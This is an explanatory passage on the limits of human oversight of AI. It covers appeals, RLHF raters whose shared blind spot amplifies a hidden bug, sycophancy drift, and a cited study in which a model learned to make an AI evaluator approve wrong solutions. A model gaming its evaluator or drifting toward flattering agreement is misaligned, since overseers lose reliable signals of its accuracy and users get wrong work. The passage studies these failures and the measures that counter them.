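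There are reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) notes that human oversight can promote dignity, legitimacy and accountability. For example, a person who is refused a benefit can ask a named official for reasons and appeal to another with the power to change the decision. An appeal can also bring out facts that were missing from the original file, which rereading the AI's output would not reveal.

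Appeals are a limited safeguard. They usually come after the harm, and many people lack the time or knowledge to appeal. They also uncover only some kinds of error, since few people appeal a mistake in their favor. A named official provides accountability only if they have real control over the decision, and without it they are in the same position as Detroit's investigators.

### When reviewers' approval trains the model

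People also review AI output when they rate a model's answers for RLHF. A rater who approves a faulty program makes the model more likely to write others like it, so the mistake does more than let one bug through, as it would at work.

Raters' random mistakes do limited damage because, unlike a weakness the raters share, they don't consistently favor any kind of output. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 500 are sound, 450 have obvious bugs and 50 have a hidden bug, such as one that lets customers reuse a discount code by typing it in lowercase. Two teams of raters each judge 90% of the programs correctly.

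| | Approved by Team A (random mistakes) | Approved by Team B (shared weakness) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 sound programs | 450 (90%) | 450 (90%) |
| 450 with an obvious bug | 45 (10%) | 0 (0%) |
| 50 with a hidden bug | 5 (10%) | 50 (100%) |

Suppose each round of training changes how often the model writes each kind of program in proportion to its approval rate. After n rounds,

share of each kind ∝ original share × (approval rate)ⁿ

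The table shows what percentage of the model's programs are then faulty.

| Rounds of training | Trained on Team A's approval | Trained on Team B's approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 11% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 22% |
| 20 | Almost 0% | 45% |
| 40 | Almost 0% | 87% |

The teams are equally accurate, and after one round their models are equally good. More training removes the effect of Team A's mistakes but magnifies the effect of Team B's. By round 40, Team B approves about 99% of its model's programs, so someone judging by the approval rate would think the model had improved greatly.

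The example assumes that the raters never learn about the hidden bug and that training continues as long as approval rises. Developers normally limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, which would slow the change or stop it early.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes a weakness people share: they often prefer answers that agree with them. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a model drifts toward agreement if the answers it would already give tend to earn a higher reward when they agree with the user. The proof assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization, but the paper also reports experiments that confirm the direction of the effect.

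In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was rewarded when an AI evaluator judged its solutions favorably. Accuracy improved at first, but with much longer training the model learned to get the evaluator to answer "Yes" for wrong solutions. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell sharply. Including known correct answers for 1% of the problems prevented the collapse. Human raters may not be as easy to exploit. Wen and colleagues presented evidence that they are, but critics have traced much of it to a flawed setup.

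This kind of training can also weaken human review after a model's release. If the people who check its output have the same blind spots as the people who rated it, the remaining errors will tend to be ones they cannot recognize. Team B's model makes no obvious mistakes, so a similar reviewer at the shop would find nothing wrong in its programs. Testing for the hidden bug during training would keep the model from being rewarded for programs that contain it.
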